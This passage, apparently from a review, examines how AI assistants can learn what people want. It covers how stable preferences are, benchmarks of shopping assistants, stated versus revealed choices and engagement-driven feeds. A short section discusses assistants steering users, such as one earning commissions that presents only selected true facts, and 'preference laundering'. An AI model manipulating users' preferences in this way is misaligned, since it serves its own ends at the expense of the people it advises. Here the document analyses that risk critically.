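Wording can have a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems that influence what people want, cites the finding that people like a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, though the numbers are equivalent.

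### Does experience settle the matter?

Many economists accept these findings but think people do have underlying preferences, which they discover through practice. On this view, people answer unreliably when a question is unfamiliar, such as how much a 33% chance of $16 is worth to them, but become consistent once they have made the same kind of decision many times and experienced the results.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less overstatement for everyday goods than for specialty goods, which people buy less often, though the two kinds of goods also differ in other ways. Kanwal and Tran review research on how choosing an option can make people value it more afterwards. This happens most when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, which suggests that settled preferences exist and are harder to change.

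Each view may be right about different attributes. Someone who has commuted for ten years probably knows what 40 minutes on a train is like, but may have no idea how much they would care about underfloor heating. Experience can help less with moral questions such as who should get a kidney, because hardly anyone makes such decisions repeatedly or finds out how they turned out.

### The same patients on different days

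Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people answer that question. Participants chose between two hypothetical patients 60 times per session, in up to ten daily sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were new, but six appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They expected almost all participants to agree on three of the six pairs and to be divided on the other three.

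In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave at least 300 answers each. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three divisive ones. In one divisive pair, one patient would gain 25 years of life, while the other would gain 20 but had waited two years longer and could work more hours. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

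In the smaller study, with 19 people, only one pair proved divisive, and people gave their usual answer to it 90% of the time. Across both studies, then, 10% to 14% of answers to divisive pairs departed from the person's usual one. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%.) That understates how often a second interview would contradict the first. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will disagree with themselves on two separate occasions with probability

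2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

The best predictor of whether someone's answers stayed the same was the gap between the two patients when judged by that person's own estimated priorities. On the divisive pairs, the correlation between this gap and stability was 0.43. Part of this link is circular, because the researchers estimated each person's priorities from the same answers whose stability they were explaining. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes in people's answers, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain them either, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual ones.

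A person with settled preferences can still waver on close calls. Under the logistic response model, someone with fixed weights picks the better option 86% of the time when the utilities differ by about 1.8. The harder question is whether the weights change from day to day.

To find out, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then checked how often two models picked the same patient across every possible pair of patients, rather than comparing the models' weights directly. The figures below come from random forests, a flexible type of model; linear models gave similar results.

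| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule applied without error, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The third row shows how much disagreement comes just from fitting models to so few answers. Real people fell 7 to 9 points short of that row, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the fixed rule never makes a mistake, so a person with constant weights who sometimes makes mistakes when the options are close would also fall short.

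Models of the same person from different days agreed only about 6 points more often than models of different people. The difference would probably have been larger with equal amounts of data, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error than the single-session models.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024), which used data from a kidney survey of the same design, suggests that a measure of answer stability adds little to a model's predictions. Adding the measure to models of the whole group raised accuracy in four of six comparisons and lowered it in two, by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction.

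People are least consistent on close calls, which is a problem for active learning because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, these cases also reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options. An adaptive system that seeks out close calls will therefore collect many answers that the person might not repeat the next day. If the weights drift as well, the system faces the problem that made active learning lose its advantage in simulations.

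### When people would rather flip a coin

A pairwise comparison also forces people to express a preference they may not have. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 122 people 15 choices between kidney patients. About half of them had to choose a patient, while the others could also say "flip a coin". Those who had the option used it for 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%.

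The usual interpretation is that people flip a coin when two options are about equally good. If so, splitting the coin flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the results of the group that had to choose. It does not:

| | Share of answers for the more popular patient |
| --- | --- |
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips split evenly | 77% |
| Could flip a coin, flips ignored | 89% |

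Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, so they leaned toward that patient but preferred not to act on it.

McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose between them overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they are allowed to. A system that didn't offer the coin flip would learn a clear preference against the heavier drinker, and might apply it to thousands of cases that most of its respondents would have left to chance.

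In a larger study, the researchers tested several explanations for indecision, and none fitted everyone. Some people flipped a coin mainly when the patients were too similar, and others when both seemed deserving. Bıyık and colleagues, who added an "About Equal" reply to their robot questions, assumed that people would choose it only when the options were similar, so their method would misinterpret answers from the second group.

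*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers like these with those of language models. People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across all sorts of cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Training four smaller models on human decisions made them flip coins more often, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. These models are no longer the newest, but the result suggests that simulated users may give a definite answer where a real person would hesitate.

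### Attributes that people can't judge yet

People may also lack a preference because they don't know enough about the options. Saracay and colleagues give the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. This person can state a budget, but has probably never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread, which affects what ground the boots suit), so asking how deep the lugs should be won't help.

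The researchers borrow a distinction from the economics of information, which sorts a product's features by what a buyer needs before judging them:

| Type of feature | What the person needs | Example | What the assistant can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Nothing more | Price, size | Ask |
| Experience | To see real options | A style they recognise when they see it | Show examples |
| Credence | Background knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

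The user model, CoPref, lists the features on which the user has formed a preference. The list starts short, and a feature is added only when the assistant raises it in a way that suits its type. The user can then judge products by that feature. Asking a question works only for search features, and examples and explanations work for those too.

To test the idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. Each person saw questions about ten features, such as neckline and material, and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% used all three replies. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for every participant, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs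 explaining.

These percentages measure only whether people had something to say after getting help, which is a weak test. Any written preference counted as a success, and nobody checked whether participants would give the same answer a week later or buy what they said they wanted. There was also no comparison group that got the same question twice without help, so some people might have answered the second time anyway.

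### Can assistants help people form preferences?

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which language models help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. There are 100 shoppers in each domain, each with a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings. The model talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the features they have learned to judge, and the pair succeeds if it is the target.

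Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it was given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to work with a shopper whose preferences were still incomplete. Missing information explains only part of the drop. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question was enough to bring out any preference, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

These are the success rates with incomplete preferences:

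| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The small, older GPT-4.1 mini did best on films and books. It typically used all five turns, whereas GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and spent more effort on searching. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. None of the models offered explanations unprompted, so no shopper formed a preference that required an explanation.

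The models also described their examples poorly, often repeating features the shopper already knew. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. That suggests a fairly easy improvement, although a real shopper might not read a description that lists every feature.

Some of the low scores may come from the benchmark itself. A language model identified which features each question referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time. The researchers assigned features to the three types using statistics on past purchases, and this put a book's author among the features that every shopper needed explained. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is too easy in other respects, because one suitable example or explanation is always enough and shoppers never change their minds.

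The simulated assistant also cannot influence which preference a shopper forms. Each shopper's preferred fabric is whatever the target item is made of, so the shopper arrives at the same answer however the assistant explains viscose and lyocell. CoPref's shoppers therefore discover preferences that the researchers have already fixed, whereas a real person may not have any to discover.

### Where does informing become steering?

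Suppose our renter has never thought about insulation. The assistant could say that a badly insulated flat costs $80 a month more to heat, that good insulation keeps out street noise, or that some well-insulated flats get too hot in summer. All three could be true. How much the renter cares about insulation will probably depend on which one they hear, and the $80 may also act as an anchor. Saying nothing also affects the choice, because the renter will then probably ignore insulation.

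*Constructive Alignment* and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) both accept that AI systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their designers intend it. The 2024 paper considers a very cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often require the system to do nothing. It would probably stop the assistant from mentioning insulation if some possible version of the renter would be worse off for hearing about it.

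Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also stress that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. A renter might welcome a lesson on heating costs but object to an assistant that gets them used to higher rents. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own ends and then appears to serve those wishes. A system rewarded for the answers it obtains would have an incentive to do this.

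Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on a system's influence:

- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it later.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- Their immediate wants should not come into lasting conflict with their longer-term goals and values.
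- When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third limit has the most explicit formula. At each step, the system measures the distance d between the preferences it expects the person to have with its help and those it would expect in a comparison case, such as advice from a human tutor. The total must stay within a budget B:

sum over steps of d(preferences with the system, preferences in the comparison case) ≤ B

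A second limit applies to each single step. The paper leaves the size of both limits open, along with the choice of comparison case.

An assistant could satisfy several of these conditions and still steer the renter. Suppose it earns a commission on well-insulated flats and mentions only the heating costs, which it reports accurately. The renter may well endorse the choice later, partly because people tend to value what they have chosen, and partly because the assistant helped to form the preferences by which the renter now judges it. The limit on how far preferences move would rule out strong steering, but it could also block useful information. For example, learning that a flat has severe damp should change a renter's mind a great deal.

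A more direct test would vary the presentation and keep the facts the same. Researchers could give similar groups of renters the same information about insulation, in different orders and from assistants with opposite interests. If the groups end up giving insulation about the same weight, the facts probably explain the change. If the weights follow the assistants' interests, the assistants are steering the renters. The test needs separate groups because a person can hear an explanation for the first time only once. The result also depends on who picks the facts, since a list that leaves out overheating in summer would favour insulation in every group.

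## Is it better to observe choices than to ask?

If the renter overstates what they would pay, an assistant could rely less on what they say and more on what they do. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers, because a real choice has consequences. But people also make real choices out of habit, by mistake, or because they can't afford anything better.

### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

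*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. In the study, 267 people each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions in their own words for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Each person's bonus came from one lottery in this second round, picked either by them or by an agent acting for them. The first 13 choices paid nothing directly, but people had a reason to take them seriously because an agent might learn from them.

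Each agent was a copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 that had to predict the new choices from one source of information:

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The agent predicted better from the person's choices than from their own instructions. The difference was statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger relative to what the agent could predict without knowing anything about the person, because instructions added six points to that baseline and choices added nine.

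The agent didn't need all 13 choices to match the instructions, because two informative ones were enough. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%, since almost everyone answers such questions the same way. Two choices between lotteries of similar value did as well as the instructions, as did two from a set designed to detect departures from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. For example, many people prefer a small prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the small one. This is inconsistent with the theory because the second pair of lotteries only divides both chances in the first by four.

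Most of the gap seems to arise because good instructions are hard to write. Claude's instructions were about six times as long as people's and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's. Morris and colleagues found that people often know what drives their choices when a table labels every feature, but knowing this may not be enough to write a rule that someone else can apply to new lotteries.

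Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. With only 13 predictions per person, one lucky guess can decide which agent did better, so these figures don't show that there are two types of person. The link between accuracy and expected utility theory is more informative. The two agents did about equally well for people whose first 13 choices showed none of the violations the researchers tested for. Each additional violation, up to four, lowered the accuracy of the agent given instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent given choices by 2.6. Less orderly preferences may be harder for people to describe but still show in their choices.

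Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Luck again makes their judgment look worse than it is, since nobody can foresee which agent will get one extra question right. But the people who picked the agent that used their own instructions expected it to do better than the other, and on average it did worse.

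The result may not carry over to choosing flats. A lottery consists of a few prizes and probabilities, all shown on the screen. A renter can write "I have a dog" in one sentence, but choices between flats would never reveal this if the listings don't mention pets.

The scoring also favoured choices. Someone who misjudges probabilities may make the same mistake in both rounds. An agent that copies the mistake gets credit for it, while one that follows the person's instructions and avoids it loses a point. The test therefore measures how well each source predicts what people will do, which can differ from what they want.

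### What else goes into a choice

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the two probably match. They are more likely to differ when people accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience, respond to marketing, or weigh the present against the future.

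Pension enrolment shows how strongly defaults can affect choices. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the plan after six months if they had to sign up. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. If choices simply revealed preferences, these figures would mean that most employees wanted to join under one form and not under the other. Laibson (2010), who co-wrote the 2008 paper, gives rounded figures for a typical firm in a lecture: 40% join if they have to sign up, 50% if signing up means ticking a box, 70% if they have to choose either way, and 90% if enrolment is automatic. Each figure comes from real choices with real money. An assistant that suggests one flat and watches the renter accept it has the same problem, because it may learn more about the effect of its suggestion than about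 the renter.

Inexperience has a similar effect. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones. Few of them would rather pay a $30 late fee than pay the bill on time, and most learn to avoid the fee. A first-time renter may choose the wrong flat for the same reason, and few people rent often enough to learn quickly.

A choice can also depend on when a person makes it. Beshears and colleagues work through a case in which someone counts everything in the future at half its value but counts the present in full. Let the renter be such a person, and let another round of viewings cost them 4 units of effort on the day and bring a benefit of 6 afterwards. A week ahead, both lie in the future, so the viewings look worthwhile:

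−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1

On the day itself, the effort counts in full:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

The renter books viewings every week and cancels them every Saturday. An observer who sees only the bookings would conclude that the renter wants to keep looking, and one who sees only the cancellations would conclude the opposite.

Choices can also reflect other people's wishes or a lack of options. An essay by Meaning Labs gives the example of someone who makes coffee to please their boss. A robot watching can't tell whether this person wants coffee, wants the boss to have coffee, or wants to keep their job. A renter who lives an hour from work may hate the commute but have found nothing closer they could afford.

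Real choices are also rare. The renter signs a lease perhaps once every year or two, so an assistant that learned only from leases would need a decade to gather as much evidence as it could get from ten minutes of questions.

### When more use means less satisfaction

Online platforms record every click. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how these records can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. The paper starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

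In their model, every user has two sides. An impulsive side reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. A reflective side decides whether to visit at all, and whether to leave whenever the impulsive side isn't interested. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side, for as long as it is still interested.
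- W is what the user could have gained by spending the time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive side. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, which lasts for 1 / (1 − q) posts on average, the user gains v − W per post. After that the user gets nothing from the posts but can't leave until one of them fails to hook the impulsive side. This phase lasts for p / (1 − p) posts on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives

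posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the reflective side stays away altogether. With v = 3 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
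| At the limit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A user who views five posts may get a utility of 1 or 10 from them, and the length of the visit doesn't show which. As a platform makes its posts steadily more moreish, use rises from two posts to six, which looks like success, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises use leaves the user with a utility of zero.

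Posts that hook people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, choosing whatever people use most is close to the best policy. The platform can't tell from the length of visits whether these conditions hold. Whether people come back can help show this, because the reflective side controls that choice. If visits get longer while fewer people come back, the platform is probably showing content that is moreish but has little value.

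The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual ones. It shows what follows if people are divided this way, but not how often they are.

### Do people want what they click on?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets mainly by predicting which ones a user would reply to, share or linger over. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in this ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

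Milli and colleagues report the differences between the ranked and the most recent tweets in standard deviations:

| Users' judgement | Ranked tweets compared with most recent |
| --- | --- |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Political tweet attacks the other side | +0.24 |
| Feelings about the other political side after reading a political tweet | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
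| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm picked. Clicks and stated wishes conflicted over political tweets, where the algorithm favoured the ones that people said they wanted less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so a company that measured only time would have seen no problem.

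The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and fewer attacks than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. People who say what they want to see may therefore get a calmer feed that agrees with them more. But the pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it, so polite tweets from opponents may just have been rare.

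These answers have the usual weaknesses of stated preferences. For example, some users may have said no to an angry tweet because that seemed the respectable answer.

Newer evidence suggests that the kind of behaviour matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or care for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The values in these posts correlated with the users' own at 0.30 on average. Among the same posts, the values in those the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

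Likes and reposts also matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly matched them, probably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and replies made up less than 7% of the reactions they recorded. Following an account and replying to a post are both real choices, but follows matched what people said they valued much better than replies did.

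### Two opposite explanations for the same choices

An observer might hope to solve these problems by collecting more behaviour, until the mistakes become obvious. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person by two things: a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. (These correspond to the utility function and the response model.) The observer sees only the result:

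behaviour = planner(reward function)

Many different pairs give the same behaviour. Take the renter who chose flat B, at $2,700 and 15 minutes from work, over flat A, at $2,400 and 40 minutes. The weights given at the start explain this choice, but so do weights with the opposite signs:

| | What the renter wants | How the renter chooses | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
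| Explanation 1 | Low rent and a short commute | Takes the flat with the higher utility | −16 | −15 | B |
| Explanation 2 | High rent and a long commute | Takes the flat with the lower utility | 16 | 15 | B |

In the second explanation, the renter always picks the flat they like less. Both explanations predict the same choice for any pair of flats, so observing more choices can't show which is right. Allowing for random errors doesn't change this. If the logistic formula is reversed along with the weights, both explanations give flat B a 73% chance of being chosen. But an assistant that believed the second explanation would help in the opposite way, by looking for the most expensive flat at the far end of the train line.

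Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle isn't enough to confidently reject the second explanation, even though that explanation seems too contrived to take seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the second explanation is almost exactly as simple as the first, because it needs only two more instructions, one to reverse the wants and one to reverse the choices.

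Other absurd explanations may be even simpler. The renter might want nothing and just carry out a fixed set of responses, or might want only to do whatever they in fact do. Either explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture. It could be wrong, because human behaviour is itself complicated, and the shortest way to generate it might be to describe what people want and the mistakes they make. Even then, the sensible explanation would be about as short as its opposite, so simplicity would not be a reason to prefer either one.

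The problem also arises with plausible explanations. Suppose the renter has twice paid an extra $200 a month for a flat with a view. The view may be worth $250 a month to them, or it may be worth only $50, with standing at the window during a viewing adding an impulse worth another $200. Both explanations predict the same decision at every viewing. The assistant could have the renter choose from a list at home, away from the window, and the renter might then refuse to pay the extra $200. But this could mean either that the renter was free of the impulse or that a list can't convey what a view is like. To decide which, the assistant needs an assumption about the conditions in which people choose well.

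Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and note that people constantly make them about each other and often agree on them. Every system described so far makes one too. The logistic response model assumes that people usually pick the option they prefer. That rules out the renter who gets everything wrong but not the impulse at the window, because the model treats mistakes as random.

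Asking the renter still requires assumptions, because an answer is another piece of behaviour. If the renter says "I hate commuting", the second explanation still fits if the renter loves commuting and always says the opposite of what they feel. Answers are useful evidence only if the listener assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

### Which should count when words and deeds conflict?

The case for relying on choices is partly that people can easily say things they don't mean, but a better argument concerns power. Anyone who may dismiss people's choices as mistakes must have a view of what is good for them, and this view can be wrong or self-serving. Beshears and colleagues think that people often choose badly, but say they would still take consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". The argument also applies to companies. An assistant that earns a commission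 on expensive flats could easily decide that a renter's habit of choosing cheap ones doesn't reflect their true wishes.

The case for asking rests on people who act against what they say they want. In American data from the early 2000s, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year in an attempt to do so. Someone who looked only at their behaviour would conclude that they wanted to smoke. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. It would be odd to ignore such people's own opinions when working out what is good for them. Asking also has a practical advantage, because a researcher can do it when people aren't facing the temptation. A researcher can ask diners four hours before dinner how many courses they want, but can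 only observe what they order once the dessert menu arrives.

Someone who favors observing choices could reply that what people say on reflection isn't always more honest than what they do. A person who spends an evening watching silly videos and then says they should have read a book may have enjoyed the videos and be repeating what people are supposed to say. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues can't settle this, because it assumes that people's reflective preferences are the right ones.

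Beshears and colleagues don't automatically favour either what people say or what they do. They would also look at what people choose when there is no default, and at what experienced people and well-informed people choose. If these choices agree with what people say and only everyday behaviour differs, as they believe is the case with pensions, an institution can reasonably recommend what people say they want or make it the default, as long as people can refuse. If the evidence is mixed, they would leave people's choices alone. This cautious approach suits a pension plan with thousands of members better than one renter, about whom there may be no other evidence.

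AI developers have to take a position on whether choices or instructions should count for more, even if they never discuss it. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the choices and the instructions, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in training. A renter who says that a short commute matters most, but has twice lived an hour from work, might therefore get different flats from different assistants. Which flats would suit them depends on why they lived so far out, and neither their stated preference nor their past leases explain that. If they couldn't afford anything closer, the leases are no evidence against what they say. If they turned down closer flats at the same rent because they liked having more space, the leases are probably the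 better guide.

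## What makes answers more reliable?

An assistant can't wait for the renter to sign several leases, so it has to rely mostly on the renter's answers. Researchers have found ways to make answers more reliable, but each works only on certain faults. For example, asking the same question twice can expose a careless renter, but not one who overstates the value of a balcony both times.

### Making answers count

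Incentive alignment means designing a study so that respondents' answers may determine what they actually receive. In the simplest version, a researcher asks a series of choice questions, draws one at random, and gives the respondent the product they picked in it, at the price shown. Any question could be drawn, so respondents do best to answer all of them honestly.

The researcher then needs to have every product in stock. A cheaper version uses a short, secret list of products. The researcher estimates each respondent's utility function from their answers and gives them the product on the list with the highest estimated utility. But respondents can't see how their answers lead to the reward, which may weaken their motivation.

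Marketing researchers ran four experiments, on pizza menus, PlayStation bundles, food processors and fitness trackers, to test whether incentive alignment and adaptive questions predict people's choices better together than alone. In the adaptive interview, respondents designed their ideal product, said which variations on it they would consider, then chose between these in a knockout tournament. The ordinary interview was a fixed series of choices. Afterwards, respondents chose from new sets of products, knowing that they might receive what they picked.

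The food-processor experiment compared all four combinations:

| Interview | Later choices predicted correctly | Median of the highest price people would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed questions, hypothetical | 23% | €370 |
| Fixed questions, real consequences | 32% | €357 |
| Adaptive, hypothetical | 38% | €193 |
| Adaptive, real consequences | 46% | €169 |

Guessing would have been right about 14% of the time. The combination also predicted best for pizza and PlayStation bundles. For fitness trackers, the researchers tested only the adaptive interview, and real consequences raised its accuracy from 36% to 45%. The two improvements seem to work separately. With real consequences, people spent about 5% longer on each question, and the adaptive interview made their choices more consistent.

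The adaptive interview took longer and included several kinds of task, so its advantage doesn't show that picking informative questions helped. Fixed questions with real consequences and adaptive questions without them predicted choices about equally well (the gap between 32% and 38% was within statistical noise). But estimates of what people would pay were almost twice as high with one method as with the other, so a company whose model predicts choices well could still set the wrong price.

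Researchers can't easily use incentive alignment for cars, prescription drugs or products that don't exist yet. Even with food processors, each participant had only a 1-in-30 chance of winning one. A flat-hunting assistant can't give away flats, but it could book viewings based on the renter's answers. A renter who carelessly said they didn't mind a long commute might then spend a Saturday visiting distant flats. This would discourage careless answers, but the renter still wouldn't have to pay for the balcony they said they wanted.

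### Warnings and second thoughts

When it is impractical to give answers real consequences, researchers often use a short script before the questions instead. They tell respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, explain why, and ask them to answer as if the money were real. Economists call this "cheap talk".

In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga reviewed 172 articles that printed their scripts. Twelve also tested whether the warning worked. Three found that it did, four had mixed results and five found that it did not. According to the review, all three successes compared hypothetical surveys with and without the warning, so they show that it lowered the amounts people stated, but not that the lower amounts were closer to what people would really pay. Some of the failures are also ambiguous. For instance, a study of mandarin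 oranges found no hypothetical bias for the warning to correct.

Warning people not to overstate also pushes their answers only downward, so it could further lower the renter's figure for a shorter commute, which may already be too low.

How researchers present the information may matter as much as its content. In *Information Videos Mitigate Hypothetical Bias in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Lin, Nayga and colleagues (2025) had 488 students in China choose between packets of beef jerky. One group had to buy what they picked in one of the questions. Four other groups made hypothetical choices after receiving a warning and an explanation of the products, each as either text or video. The wording was the same in both formats.

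When the purchase was real, students valued plant-based jerky at 5 yuan less per 50 grams than ordinary jerky. The gap was 7.6 yuan in the hypothetical group that read both texts and 5.7 yuan in the one that watched both videos. The videos did much less to make answers about a low-carbon label more accurate. Students would pay about 1.3 yuan extra for the label in a real purchase, and all four hypothetical groups overstated this by 57% to 71%, although the difference was not statistically significant in the group that watched both videos. Everyone in that group could define the label correctly, compared with 90% of those who only read about it, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the overstatement. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to appear environmentally responsible. All four hypothetical groups received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

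Certainty ratings help identify people who say yes when they are only leaning that way. After each answer, the researcher asks how sure the person is and counts an unsure yes as a no. Haghani and colleagues describe an early study in which hypothetical donations significantly exceeded real ones, but not when the researchers counted only people who were very certain. A later meta-analysis found that certainty ratings correct stated amounts more effectively than warnings do, but can overcorrect.

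The estimate depends heavily on how sure a person has to be for their "yes" to count. Suppose 60 out of 100 renters say they would pay $60 a month for a balcony. Of these, 45 rate their certainty at 7 or more out of 10, and 30 rate it at 9 or more. The estimated share of renters who would pay is then 60%, 45% or 30%, and the answers alone can't show which figure is right. One comparison of methods, reviewed by Haghani and colleagues, found that the wrong adjustment can increase the bias.

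Discarding unsure answers would also work poorly in an adaptive interview, because the system often asks about close calls on purpose. It is better to keep these answers but treat them as noisier in the response model.

Other remedies try to make people think harder or answer more honestly. In studies of vaccine choices, people who had a night to think said they would pay up to about 40% less. But in a study of cash payments for using toilets or similar hygiene measures in Africa, extra time moved people's answers further from what they later did. Three of the four choice experiments that asked people to swear an oath of honesty found no change in the amounts they stated. Reminding people before every question that they can reject all the options looks more promising. This reduced or eliminated the bias in one experiment that compared people's answers with real payments for unfamiliar foods.

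### Giving people more ways to answer
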